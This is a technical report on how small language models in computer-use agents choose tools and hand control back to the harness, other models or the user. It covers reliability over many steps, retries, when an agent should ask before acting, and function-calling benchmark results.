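# Tool selection and control handoffs by small models in computer-use agents, and the effect of the harness

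## How a model and its harness divide the work

A computer-use agent is a language model that operates a browser, desktop, phone or terminal on a person's behalf. The model only produces text, which a surrounding program called the harness (or "scaffolding" in some papers) turns into clicks, commands and saved files. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines the harness as the part that controls what the model sees, which tools it may call, how results come back and when the run may stop. Either the model or the harness can therefore cause a task to fail. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a score for "an agent" measures the harness and model together.

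Many developers want the model to be small enough to run on a user's own machine or a single workstation. At present that means roughly 1 to 30 billion parameters, the learned numbers that make up a model, but the range changes with the hardware. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper arguing that small models suffice for most agent work, set the limit at about 10 billion for 2025, while Sharma and Mehta (2025), in *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems*, went up to 12 billion and occasionally 20. Developers favor small models for their cost, speed and privacy. By the position paper's estimate, a 7-billion-parameter model is 10 to 30 times more efficient to serve than one of 70 to 175 billion, counting delay, energy and computation. Privacy matters more for a computer-use agent than for a chatbot because the agent sees whatever is on the screen,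 and a local model lets all of that stay on the user's machine.

### The agent loop

In an invented example, a user types, "Find me a hotel in Lisbon for 12 to 14 March, under €150 a night. Ask me before you book, and save the receipt to a file."

The harness first builds a prompt from standing instructions, some facts about the machine, the user's request and a set of tool schemas, which are machine-readable descriptions of each tool's name, purpose and parameters. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) lists the tools that OpenAI's coding agent Codex includes in the prompt: its own tools for running commands and keeping a plan, a web search that OpenAI's servers provide, and any outside tools the user has connected.

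Outside tools usually reach an agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that other services use to publish tools to agents. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). A tool definition includes a unique name, a description and a schema for the expected inputs (Model Context Protocol specification, 2025). A harness can also offer desktop actions through an MCP server, as the one in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) does with 14 of them. The protocol's designers call tools "model-controlled" (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026), so the model handles tool selection, the choice of which tool to call or whether to call one at all.

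The model now returns either text for the user or a tool call. For the hotel task the sensible reply is a call, shown here in a slightly simplified version of the format Codex uses:

```json
{
  "type": "function_call",
  "name": "search_hotels",
  "arguments": {
    "city": "Lisbon",
    "check_in": "2027-03-12",
    "check_out": "2027-03-14",
    "max_price_eur": 150
  },
  "call_id": "call_01"
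}
```

The search has not run yet. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, a catalogue of design decisions drawn from building one harness and testing ten others by hand, Joshi (2026) calls the model's reply "a request, not a decision". The harness parses the JSON, checks that the tool exists and that the arguments fit its schema, and applies its permission rules. It may also run a hook, a fixed check before or after a call that can block it. For example, a hook could refuse any payment for which the harness has no recorded approval. If the call passes, the harness runs the search, appends the result to the conversation under the same `call_id`, and sends the entire updated prompt back to the model.

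Joshi defines a step as one request to the model and the tool runs that follow it. A turn lasts from the user's message until the harness gives control back to the user, and Bolin notes that one turn can include hundreds of tool calls. Codex sends the full history with each request, so the prompt keeps growing. Once it passes a set length, the harness replaces the older part with a summary. If the summary omits an instruction such as "ask me before you book", the model may book without asking, and the harness's error can look like the model's.

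### Five handoffs

A handoff is a point where the model passes control to the harness, another model or the user. The search was a handoff because the model made a tool call to the harness.

Suppose the search returns three hotels, but only a hotel's own website shows which rooms are free. The model that plans the task, called the orchestrator, can then delegate to a browser model, which checks the dates and fills in the form as far as the payment page. The orchestrator resumes when the result comes back. (Microsoft Research's *MagenticLite, MagenticBrain, Fara1.5* describes an experimental system, MagenticLite, that pairs a 14-billion-parameter orchestrator with a 9-billion-parameter browser model in this way.) Next, the orchestrator gives the user the room, price and cancellation terms and asks whether to book. The user answers: "Yes, book it, and tell my team on our work chat." No available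 tool reaches the work chat, so for that part of the request the orchestrator should call no tool and tell the user why. After the booking goes through, the orchestrator saves the receipt and emits a termination signal, a special output that signals to the harness that the task is over.

At each of these points the model can err in two ways. It takes a false action when it proceeds but should have asked, declined or stopped. It makes a false deferral when it asks, refuses or stops but should have acted. Delegation allows the same two kinds of error, because the orchestrator can keep work it should pass on or pass on work it should do itself.

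| Handoff | False action | False deferral |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call to the harness | Searches again after the user has chosen a hotel | Writes "I will now search for hotels" and makes no call |
| Delegation to another model | Tries to work the hotel's website with tools meant for files | Sends the browser model to save a file it could write itself |
| Question to the user | Pays without asking | Asks for the dates, which the request already gave |
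| Empty or declined action | Emails the team from a guessed address, for want of a chat tool | Declines to search although a search tool is available |
| Termination signal | Carries on after saving the receipt and books a second room | Ends the run before saving the receipt |

The effect of an error depends partly on the harness. In Codex, a turn ends when the model stops calling tools and writes a message, so a model that only announces its next step ends the turn before doing it. Joshi describes an alternative in which the model must call a finishing tool, which lets the harness check for unfinished background work first. But if the model writes an introductory sentence beside the finishing call, a poorly designed harness treats that sentence as the final answer and stops early. Small models built for computer use tend to signal the end explicitly, with `Terminate` in *Fara-7B* (2025)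 and `finished(content=...)` in the action list that *Lost in Recovery* (2026) prints for UI-TARS-1.5-7B. The harness can also end a turn itself, at a spending cap or a step limit (about 100 steps in Joshi's own harness).

Questions to the user are harder to get right, because whether the agent should pause depends on what the user has already said. A critical point is a step at which the agent should consult the user because it lacks information, or lacks permission for an irreversible action. In *Fara-1.5*, a report on Microsoft browser models of 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) sort requests into eight types by three yes-or-no conditions: whether the user has authorised the irreversible step, has fully specified the task, and has supplied the necessary personal data. One example, similar to the hotel task, is a request for a standard room on given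 dates with no permission to submit. The agent should fill in what it knows, ask for the required fields it lacks, then ask for permission and submit only if the user grants it. When all three conditions hold, the agent should submit without pausing, and pausing is a false deferral.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes clarification, where the agent seeks information and keeps control, from handing the decision to someone else. Waiting to hand over may produce evidence about whether the agent needs help, but handing over is most useful before an irreversible step and may become less useful as side effects accumulate. For example, asking about cancellation terms is of little use after payment.

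Models, including large ones, ask users unnecessary questions and also fail to ask necessary ones. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) counted 609 questions from a group of agents that included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Only 24% concerned a requirement the user had left out, while 53% concerned one the user had already stated and the rest concerned no requirement. Telling agents to ask more can reduce one error while worsening the other. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of phone agents, adding a clarification phase could raise both task success and the share of necessary questions that agents asked, while lowering the proportion of their questions that were necessary.

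Tests of declining likewise need both requests the model should decline and requests it should carry out. Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model*, gave a 0.8-billion-parameter model 116 home-automation requests, 39 of them for devices the site did not have. The model returned an empty action list every time, so it scored perfectly on those 39 and carried out none of the other 77.

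### Three properties of a call

The term "tool-calling accuracy" often covers three properties, and a call can have some without the others. The call may be well-formed, so that the harness can parse it. It may name the right tool with the right arguments. And it may come at a time when the model should act. A hotel search with a missing bracket lacks the first property. A well-formed search for Lima, when the user asked for another city, lacks the second. A booking call for the right room and dates, sent before the user has agreed, lacks only the third, but it is the most damaging of the three errors.

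Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured the properties separately on two parts of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test. In one part, each request needs a function call, and a checker compares the model's call with the expected function and arguments without executing anything. In the other part, no function applies and the model should decline. Verma also repeated the test with the output format enforced.

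| Model | Well-formed | Well-formed, format enforced | Right function and arguments | Right function and arguments, format enforced | Declines when no tool applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.5% | 100% | 52.0% | 57.5% | 91.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 100% | 55.5% | 55.5% | 79.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 100% | 54.5% | 54.5% | 46.0% |

Llama and Mistral score about the same on the first four measures, but Mistral called a function on more than half of the requests where none applied. These are older models and the samples were modest (40 items per category, five seeds), so the absolute scores are a poor guide to the small models of late 2026. The more useful result is that models with similar scores on some measures can differ on another.

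Constrained decoding enforces the format. Before writing each token (a word or part of one), a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) describes the usual procedure. For each token *j*, a checker tests whether the text so far plus that token could still lead to permitted output, and sets *m<sub>j</sub>* to 1 if it could and 0 if it couldn't. The decoder then sets the probability of every failing token to zero and samples from the rest, so token *j* appears with probability *m<sub>j</sub>p<sub>j</sub>* / Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *m<sub>i</sub>p<sub>i</sub>*, where *p<sub>j</sub>* is the model's original probability for that token.

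Enforcing a schema guarantees only the form of a call. "Lisbon" and "Lima" are both strings, so a schema that requires a string accepts either. Qwen3-8B did gain 5.5 points on function and arguments when Verma enforced the format, but this may be because the parser had been rejecting some calls that were already right in substance. A tighter list of permitted values doesn't correct a wrong decision to act either. In the home-automation tests, models issued 70 commands in response to impossible requests. Kasnesis and colleagues point out that a list restricted to real devices would still have allowed 53 of these commands, because they named a real device in the building.

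Restricting a model's answers to a fixed list can also make it worse at deciding whether to use a tool. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, tested Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters in English and Korean, on 200 requests that needed a tool and 200 matched requests that did not. Lee compared unrestricted answers with answers limited to ten tool names plus "None". With the restriction, the models picked the right tool more often in all six combinations of model and language, by 10 to 63 points. In four of the six, they correctly declined to use a tool less often, by 9 to 30 points, and the other two showed no clear change. If a harness leaves "None" off the list, the model cannot decline at all.

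The opposite failure occurs when a harness imposes a format meant for the final answer on the whole run. In *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, Li, Zhang and Lv (2026) found that several models stopped calling tools altogether but still produced valid JSON. The models wrote tool calls between special tags that the answer format did not permit, so the mask enforcing that format blocked every tool call. The models called tools again once the researchers split the work into two passes and enforced the format only on the final response. The harness had caused the false deferral, but anyone reading only the output would have blamed the model.

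### Success once and success every time

A model's output varies from run to run, so a single attempt at a task is weak evidence. Two measures use repeated runs instead. Pass@k is the share of tasks an agent solves in at least one of *k* runs, and pass^k is the share it solves in all *k*. If each run of a task succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one run succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup> and the chance that all of them succeed is *p*<sup>*k*</sup>. In Anthropic's example of three runs with a 75% success rate, all three succeed about 42% of the time and at least one succeeds about 98% of the time.

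Testers have to run each task several times to measure pass^k for a set of tasks, because it can't be calculated from the average success rate when tasks differ in difficulty. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on one task and 50% on another averages 70%. Cubing that average gives 34%, but the agent's actual pass^3 is the mean of 0.9 cubed and 0.5 cubed, about 43%.

Pass@k suits work where someone can throw away the bad attempts, such as writing code that is checked against tests. For handoffs, pass^k is usually the better measure, because if an agent pays for the wrong room on one run, a correct later run doesn't undo the payment.

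## What theory predicts about errors at handoffs

### The argument that small models suffice

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* makes the main argument for trusting small models with agent work. It argues that most calls an agent makes are narrow and repetitive, so a small model can handle them and developers need a large one only for the rest. Sharma and Mehta agree, reserving large models for cases such as safety-critical judgment and synthesizing very long texts. All four premises of the argument are open to objection.

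The first premise is that agents use only a small part of what a language model can do, because their prompts confine it to a few tasks. The position paper looks at three open-source agents and estimates that specialised small models could handle 60% of the calls in MetaGPT (which imitates a software company), 40% in Open Operator (which automates workflows) and 70% in Cradle (which operates graphical programs from screenshots). These figures are judgments about what each agent uses its model for, and the paper reports no tests with the models swapped. In Cradle, according to the paper, small models would struggle with changing interfaces and unstructured errors. An agent should often hand back control in those situations, so a model could handle 70% of the calls and still be unreliable at handoffs.

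A call is also narrow only if something has already divided the task. *Should SLMs Be in the Driver's Seat?* (Radovič, Canini and Pejović, 2026) tested this on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps. When models had to choose every action themselves, none under 5 billion parameters solved more than 5.9% of the tasks, and those under 2 billion solved none. In another setup, a larger model wrote a program for each task, and the program called a small model only to answer single questions about the user's data. When the answer was a short value or a choice from a list, a 2-billion-parameter model gave the same answer as a 9-billion one in 91.6% of calls (the 9-billion model agreed with itself in 97.0%). With a 27-billion-parameter planner, adding the 2-billion model raised task success from 45.8% to 61.3%. The premise therefore holds much better for answering questions within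 a plan than for running the task, and most handoffs are part of running the task.

The argument also depends on small models being good enough at the narrow calls. As evidence, the position paper cites benchmark scores such as those of xLAM-2-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at tool calling. It also addresses the objection that a large model will always understand language better than a small one of the same generation. It replies that developers can fine-tune the small model, let it reason for longer, and give it subtasks so simple that broader understanding adds little.

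Two models with the same score on a single call can differ greatly over many steps. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the two 4-billion-parameter models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but larger models kept the total right for many more turns. Even the best model, with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

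The third premise is about cost. The position paper concedes that a provider can keep the servers for one general model busier than those for many specialised models, and it leaves the question of cost open. This matters less to someone who runs the model on their own machine. But failed runs also use time and energy, so a model with cheaper calls does not always complete tasks more cheaply.

Finally, the argument assumes that an agent can mix models, with a large one taking the difficult calls. This is technically easy, but something has to decide which calls are difficult. If the small model decides, the arrangement depends on its judgment about when to hand over, which is the ability in question. (Escalation in practice comes up under the experiments that adapt the harness.)

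### Errors over a long run

Suppose a task takes *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p* regardless of earlier steps, and any error makes the run fail. The run then succeeds with probability *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. At 95% per step, a 20-step run has a 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36%, chance of success.

Sinha and colleagues rearrange the formula to show that a task can be about ln *s* / ln *p* steps long before the chance of success falls to a chosen level *s*. For a 50% chance of success, that gives 14 steps at 95% accuracy per step, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Improving accuracy per step from 95% to 99% makes the feasible task about five times as long, even though the gain looks minor on a test of single calls.

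An error at one step can make errors at later steps more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this by putting wrong answers into the chat history and measuring accuracy at turn 100. The more errors they inserted, the further accuracy fell, beyond the effect of a long history alone. Larger models were no less affected, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided the problem. A harness could reduce this effect by removing failed attempts from the history, although that might also remove a useful record of what went wrong.

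Dependence can also make long runs more successful than the formula predicts. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 linked requests to simulated web services. If successes on the subtasks were independent, the models' scores on individual subtasks would imply 41.4% success on the longest chains, but the models achieved 74.4%. Part of the gap may come from the grader, which did not check every intermediate step. The researchers also suggest that a model that handles the early parts of a particular simulated service tends to handle the later parts too.

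*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, calls independent compounding of errors a useful null model, but suggests that runs tend either to go well or to derail badly. The model shows how much small differences per step can matter, but it is a poor forecast for any particular agent.

### What a retry adds

A harness can check each step and retry the ones that fail. Let *d* be the probability that it detects a failed step, and suppose that it retries once, with the same chance of success as before. A step now succeeds either at the first attempt or by failing, being caught and succeeding at the second, so its overall chance of success is

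*p*′ = *p* + (1 − *p*)*dp*.

With *p* = 0.95 and *d* = 0.8, *p*′ is 0.988, and the chance of completing 20 steps rises from 0.36 to about 0.79. In theory, a fairly good check more than doubles the success rate without changing the model.

The last *p* in the formula assumes that the retry is a fresh attempt. If the model repeats its mistake instead, retrying gains nothing. False alarms also reduce the gain. If the check wrongly rejects a share *f* of correct steps and the harness retries those too, the formula becomes *p*′ = *p* + *p*(1 − *p*)(*d* − *f*), so retrying helps only if the check flags a larger share of wrong steps than of correct ones.

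| Check and retry | Success per step | Success over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 36% |
| Detects 80% of failures, retries independent | 98.8% | 79% |
| Same, but also rejects 10% of correct steps | 98.3% | 71% |
| Detects 80%, half of retries repeat the mistake | 96.9% | 53% |
| Detects 80%, every retry repeats the mistake | 95.0% | 36% |

How often mistakes recur depends on what information the model receives about the failure. In tests by Radovič and colleagues, the planner received an error message whenever its program failed, then wrote a new program. The new program failed with the same type of error in 8% to 56% of cases, depending on the type. The rate was highest when the small model had reported that the data it received did not contain the answer. In these cases a small model was handing off to a larger one, and the handoff often failed because the message didn't include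 enough information for the planner to work out the cause.

Agents often miss errors even when the run's record contains evidence of them. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used Claude to annotate 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failed runs, so it leaves out errors that agents caught and corrected. Still, the results suggest that a harness could detect more failures by having a separate checker read evidence the run has already produced.

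Wang and colleagues also use a simple mathematical model of recovery, in which an error can persist for a while before it does lasting damage. In their example, an error-free run has a 3% chance of picking up an error at each step, and an uncorrected error has a 5% chance per step of becoming irreversible. If the agent never recovers, about 10% of runs avoid irreversible failure over 100 steps. With a 25% chance of recovery per step, about 60% do. Catching an error a few steps late can therefore still be worthwhile, although the numbers are only illustrative.

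A retry is safe only if the first attempt had no effect. If the confirmation of a hotel payment is lost, for instance, the agent may pay twice. Wang and colleagues cite a benchmark, UndoBench, in which simple retries after a lost confirmation duplicated the external effect in 53% of trials. In another benchmark, LIMBO, attaching an identifier to each request cut duplicates from 28% to 4% by letting the receiving service recognise repeats. The harness is the natural place to assign that identifier, because the model may word its request differently when it retries.

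### Why the same task succeeds on one run and fails on another

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues ran agents repeatedly on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026). Agent S3, a harness running GPT-5, solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten runs (pass@10) but about 36% in all ten (pass^10).

These two figures show that some tasks have a higher chance of success than others. If every task had the same chance, a pass^10 of 36% would require that chance to be 0.36<sup>1/10</sup>, or about 90%. The chance of failing all ten runs would then be almost zero, and pass@10 would be practically 100%. Instead, the agent solved about 36% of the tasks in all ten runs, 22% in none, and the other 42% in only some. An average success rate doesn't show these differences, which matter to a user who gives the agent the same kind of task every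 day.

The study examined three sources of unreliability: randomness during a run, ambiguous instructions, and changes of plan between runs. To remove randomness, the researchers made models always pick their most probable output. This raised pass^3 from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B and from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA, but lowered it from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B. Adding a fixed plan returned Qwen to about its original score. Small cosmetic changes to the screen lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 61.2% to 55.7%, so an agent with no randomness of its own could still behave differently from day to day.

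Clearer instructions helped more. The researchers rewrote each task to state what the grader would check. Separately, they allowed up to five retries after a failure, with either a bare message to try again or specific feedback from a simulated user.

| Model | Original pass^3 | Clarified instructions | Bare retries | Retries with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (Agent S3) | 45.4% | 57.6% | 55.7% | 63.2% |
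| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 67.3% | 66.8% | 70.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 35.7% | 38.2% | 49.6% | 63.4% |

Retries with feedback worked best for all three models, but the simulated user had information about what the grader required and why the attempt had failed. A real user may not notice the failure at all, so the gains probably overstate what asking the user would achieve. The researchers did not try these remedies on the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models.

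The bare retries test the retry formula, because here the grader detected every failure. GPT-5 succeeded on 57.6% of single runs. If each retry had been a fresh attempt with that chance of success, five retries would have raised the total to about 99%, but it rose only to 64.5%. Part of the shortfall reflects tasks the agent could never do. However, the agent reached 78% over ten separate runs, so retrying after a failure seems to have been less effective than starting again.

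Changes of plan were the hardest source to remove. The researchers compared successful and failed runs, extracted a plan, and gave it to the agent for its next attempts. After two rounds of this, pass^3 with clarified instructions rose from 57.6% to 65.1% for GPT-5 and from 38.2% to 42.4% for Kimi, but fell from 67.3% to 66.2% for Claude.

### When an agent should hand back control

Retrying cannot undo a payment, so before an irreversible step the agent has to choose between acting and asking. Let *r* be the probability that the action is wrong, *C*<sub>act</sub> the cost of a wrong action and *C*<sub>ask</sub> the cost of a needless question. Acting has an expected cost of *rC*<sub>act</sub>. Asking has an expected cost of (1 − *r*)*C*<sub>ask</sub>, because the question is needless only if the action would have been right. The agent should therefore ask when *rC*<sub>act</sub> is greater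 than (1 − *r*)*C*<sub>ask</sub>, which is the same as

*r* > *C*<sub>ask</sub> / (*C*<sub>ask</sub> + *C*<sub>act</sub>).

If a wrong payment is 100 times as bad as a needless question, the agent should ask whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 1/101, or just under 1%. For a hotel search, where a mistake is about as bad as a needless question, the threshold is 50%, so the agent should usually just search.

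This calculation assumes that asking always prevents the error. If the user would notice only half of the wrong payments when asked, the threshold doubles to about 2%.

The rule works only if the agent's estimate of *r* is calibrated, meaning that about 1% of the actions it rates as 1% risks turn out wrong. Suppose a model estimates the risk of a payment at 0.5% when it is really 5%. Under the rule, it makes the payment, and the expected harm is equal to that of five needless questions. The expected harm of asking would have been less than that of one.

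A perfectly calibrated model can still ask too often. One that gets 5% of payments wrong and always reports a 5% risk would ask every time. To ask less often without making more mistakes, it must distinguish risky payments from safe ones. Wang and colleagues cite a test of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of the cases from one system and 29.6% from the other.

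Low thresholds are also hard to test. It takes about 300 payments without an error to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 1%.

An agent finishing a task is weak evidence that it has done the task correctly. In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan and colleagues let agents ask for clarification or report that they were blocked, but agents did so in only 7 of 219 failed runs on the longest chains. In the other 212, they submitted an answer that failed the grader. Those tasks were solvable, so stopping would not have been ideal, but the agents gave the harness almost no warning that anything was wrong.

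A harness can use a hook to require approval before every payment, however confident the model is, though some of these requests will be unnecessary. Measured rates of false actions and false deferrals from a deployed system appear later in this report.

### How long a task a small model can handle

Siraj and Barbati (2026), in *When Is Smaller Greener?*, ask at what length of task a small model stops being the more efficient choice. They count the energy, time or money used per completed task, including failed attempts. If a model uses energy *e* per step, an attempt of *n* steps uses *en* and succeeds with probability *p*<sup>*n*</sup>, so each completed task costs *en* / *p*<sup>*n*</sup> on average. A small model *a* uses less than a larger, more reliable model *b* as long as the task is shorter than

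*n*\* = ln(*e<sub>b</sub>* / *e<sub>a</sub>*) / ln(*p<sub>b</sub>* / *p<sub>a</sub>*).

For example, suppose the small model is right on 95% of steps, the large one on 99%, and the small one uses a tenth of the energy per step. On 20-step tasks, the small model uses about a quarter as much energy per completed task as the large one. Beyond about 56 steps, it uses more than the large one. The task length at which the small model loses its advantage may be different for time and money. Between the shortest and longest of these lengths, the choice depends on which resource matters most to the user.

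The formula assumes that steps are independent, that one error makes the whole attempt fail, and that every attempt runs to the end. It also assumes that failed attempts are detected and that retrying does no harm. Siraj and Barbati show that, even without independence, there is at most one crossover if the energy ratio is constant and the small model's chance of success, relative to the large one's, keeps falling as tasks get longer.

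When the first attempt has to succeed, reliability matters more than efficiency. For a 90% chance of success on the first attempt, a model that gets 95% of steps right can take on a task of only 2 steps, while one that gets 99% right can take on a task of 10.

The researchers tried the formula on 15 open models of 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, all running on one consumer graphics card. In one task, the model kept the running total of a customer's order. In the other, it answered each customer request with a tool call, and a step counted as correct only if the tool and all its arguments were right. For tool calls, the most energy-efficient model changed quickly as tasks became longer:

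| Steps in the tool-calling task | Least energy per completed task | Correct calls per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Llama 3.2 1B | 84.0% |
| 5 to about 20 | Qwen3 1.7B | 91.5% |
| About 20 to 30 | Ministral 3 3B | 95.1% |
| About 30 to 50 or 60 | Ministral 3 8B | 97.0% |
| Longer | Qwen3.8 27B | 98.8% |

In the running-total task, by contrast, Llama 3.2 3B was the most efficient model from 3 steps to about 100. A general ranking of models would not show this difference, so developers have to measure reliability on the kind of task the agent will do.

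The formula's prediction fell within the margin of error for 72 of the 88 crossovers that Siraj and Barbati observed. However, they fitted and tested the formula on the same runs, with only 15 per model and task, so its accuracy on new tasks is unknown. No model, including the largest, had a 90% chance of completing a tool-calling task of more than about 9 steps on the first attempt. Siraj and Barbati recommend changing longer tasks that need this reliability, for example by having a person confirm each irreversible step.

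Every step of the pilot required an answer, either a new total or a tool call, so it did not test whether a model would decline or ask when it should. Its harness also gave the models little help. The tools returned only "ok", and the model had to work out the current state of the customer's account from the conversation.

With more help from the harness, a small model might complete long tasks using much less energy than a large one. Qwen3 1.7B completed none of the 50-step tool tasks, but it used about 0.2 kilojoules per completed 10-step task. If a harness could split a 50-step task into five parts, give the model the current state at the start of each, catch every error and undo failed attempts, the small model would need roughly 1 kilojoule for the whole task. The 27-billion-parameter model used 12.2 kilojoules to complete the 50 steps as a single task.

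## Benchmarks of tool selection by small models

Formulas for long runs need a success rate per step, and most such rates come from benchmarks of function calling, or tool calling. The standard one is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which Verma used. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* and found that the best models were strong at single calls but still weak at memory, changing situations and long tasks. The gap is wider for small models. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, report that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model got 88.0% of one set of single-turn requests right and 21.9% of multi-turn conversations.

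### How the leaderboard scores a call

The current version, BFCL V4, has 5,106 test items by the count in EvalScope's *bfcl v4*, a page of documentation for an evaluation tool. Its main groups work as follows:

| Group | What the model has to do | What the checker compares |
|---|---|---|
| Non-live | Answer requests written by the benchmark's authors with one call, a choice among several functions, or several calls at once | The parsed call with a reference call |
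| Live | The same, for requests that users contributed | The parsed call with a reference call |
| Irrelevance | Make no call, because none of the functions fits | Whether the model made a call |
| Multi-turn | Work through a conversation using simulated services | The state of the services after each turn |

V4 also has groups for web search and memory.

As in Verma's tests, the checker does not run single calls. A hotel search with the right function but the wrong date fails.

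The multi-turn tasks consist of 200 conversations, each in four versions, and use eight simulated services, including a file system, messaging, share trading and travel booking. The checker runs the model's calls on one copy of the services and the reference calls on another. A turn passes if both copies end in the same visible state and the model's results include every result the reference calls returned. The base version gives the model everything it needs. Of the other three, one withholds a function until a later turn, one withholds a parameter until a later turn, and one makes the context much longer.

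In a separate study, *CAREFUL-Bench*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) read the checker's code and found that it misses some errors that matter a great deal at handoffs. It does not penalise extra calls if the final state is correct, so a model can delete a file, recreate it and still pass. The simulated user follows a script and never answers questions, and a turn fails if the model asks a question where the reference calls a function. Of the 734 turns in the base version, 322 include a destructive action such as deleting a file, sending a message or placing an order, and only three require no call. In the versions with missing functions or parameters, about one turn in five rewards a request for information, but no turn in any version rewards a request for permission. The official score therefore penalises nearly every pause in the base version and misses many false actions.

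### Scores of small and large models

Alibaba has published V4 totals for its Qwen models and for competitors' models. The large models' scores below come from *Qwen3.5*, a February 2026 announcement by Alibaba Cloud, and the small models' scores come from the model card by Alibaba's Qwen team.

| Model | Total parameters | BFCL V4 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Undisclosed | 77.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397 billion | 72.9 |
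| Gemini 3 Pro | Undisclosed | 72.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | 66.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | Undisclosed | 63.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 50.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 30 billion | 42.4 |

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have released newer models since, so the table understates the gap between small models and today's best. Still, a 9-billion-parameter model in the table outscored a leading commercial model from the previous winter.

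Totals from different companies may not be comparable. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) notes that the official total is not a plain mean of the categories. However, *Mellum2 12B A2.5B Thinking*, JetBrains' model card for a 12-billion-parameter model, reports a plain mean of five parts.

A total score also hides large differences between categories. When a request requires choosing among several functions, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model is right 94.5% of the time, and *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (2026) reports 96.0% for Qwen3-32B, which is eight times as large. On multi-turn conversations, the larger model averages 46.4%, more than twice the smaller one's 21.9%. The smaller model is better at declining when no function fits, scoring 88.8% against 80.0%. These results come from two separate studies, so differences of a few points mean little.

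### What reasoning and the calling format change

Some small models can write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Small Reasoning Models are Instruction Followers in Function Calling*, Taheri, Naaman and colleagues (2026) tested four Qwen3 models with this reasoning on and off, using the single-turn parts of BFCL V3, the previous version of the benchmark.

| Model | Live, no reasoning | Live, reasoning | Non-live, no reasoning | Non-live, reasoning |
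|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 22.9% | 57.7% | 62.3% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 65.0% | 72.8% | 81.1% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.6% | 86.7% | 91.9% | 94.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.5% | 83.3% | 93.8% | 94.9% |

Reasoning helped every model, especially on the messier requests from users. With reasoning, the 4-billion-parameter model did at least as well as the 8-billion-parameter one on live requests. Reasoning also takes longer: in the CAREFUL-Bench runs, Qwen3 models that reasoned wrote about 400 tokens per step, compared with about 30 for models that called tools directly.

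The study's main claim is about the format of tool calls. Models usually call tools in a native format, with special tokens learned in training. Taheri and colleagues instead had a separate small model make the calls. They described the tools to it in ordinary instructions, and it answered as if in a normal chat. They call this instruction-followed function calling, and they compared it with native calling and with a simpler method that also describes the tools in the prompt but uses one model for everything.

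On live requests, Qwen3-4B scored 86.7% with the new method, 82.8% with simple prompting and 81.5% in native format. Three test items account for about 4 of the 5 points gained over the native format. The score is an unweighted average of four categories, two of which have only 16 and 24 items, and the new method got two more items right in one of these and one more in the other. These item counts are EvalScope's for V4, but the V3 percentages fit them.

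The gain on non-live requests comes almost entirely from the simplest category, where the score rose from 75.3% to 96.0%. This rise might come from testing the two methods on different programming languages. BFCL's score for this category averages requests in Python, Java and JavaScript, and a related 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 95.5% on the Python requests but 75.2% on the average of all three. If Taheri and colleagues tested their own method on Python alone and the native format on all three languages, the scores would differ by about this much even if their method were no better.

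The new method also did worse in some cases. Qwen3-1.7B scored slightly higher on live requests in its native format, and the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4 Mini scored 62.5% with simple prompting but 44.3% with the new method. The study also reports that Qwen3-4B beat GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in most categories. However, the large models ran only in native format, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the format.

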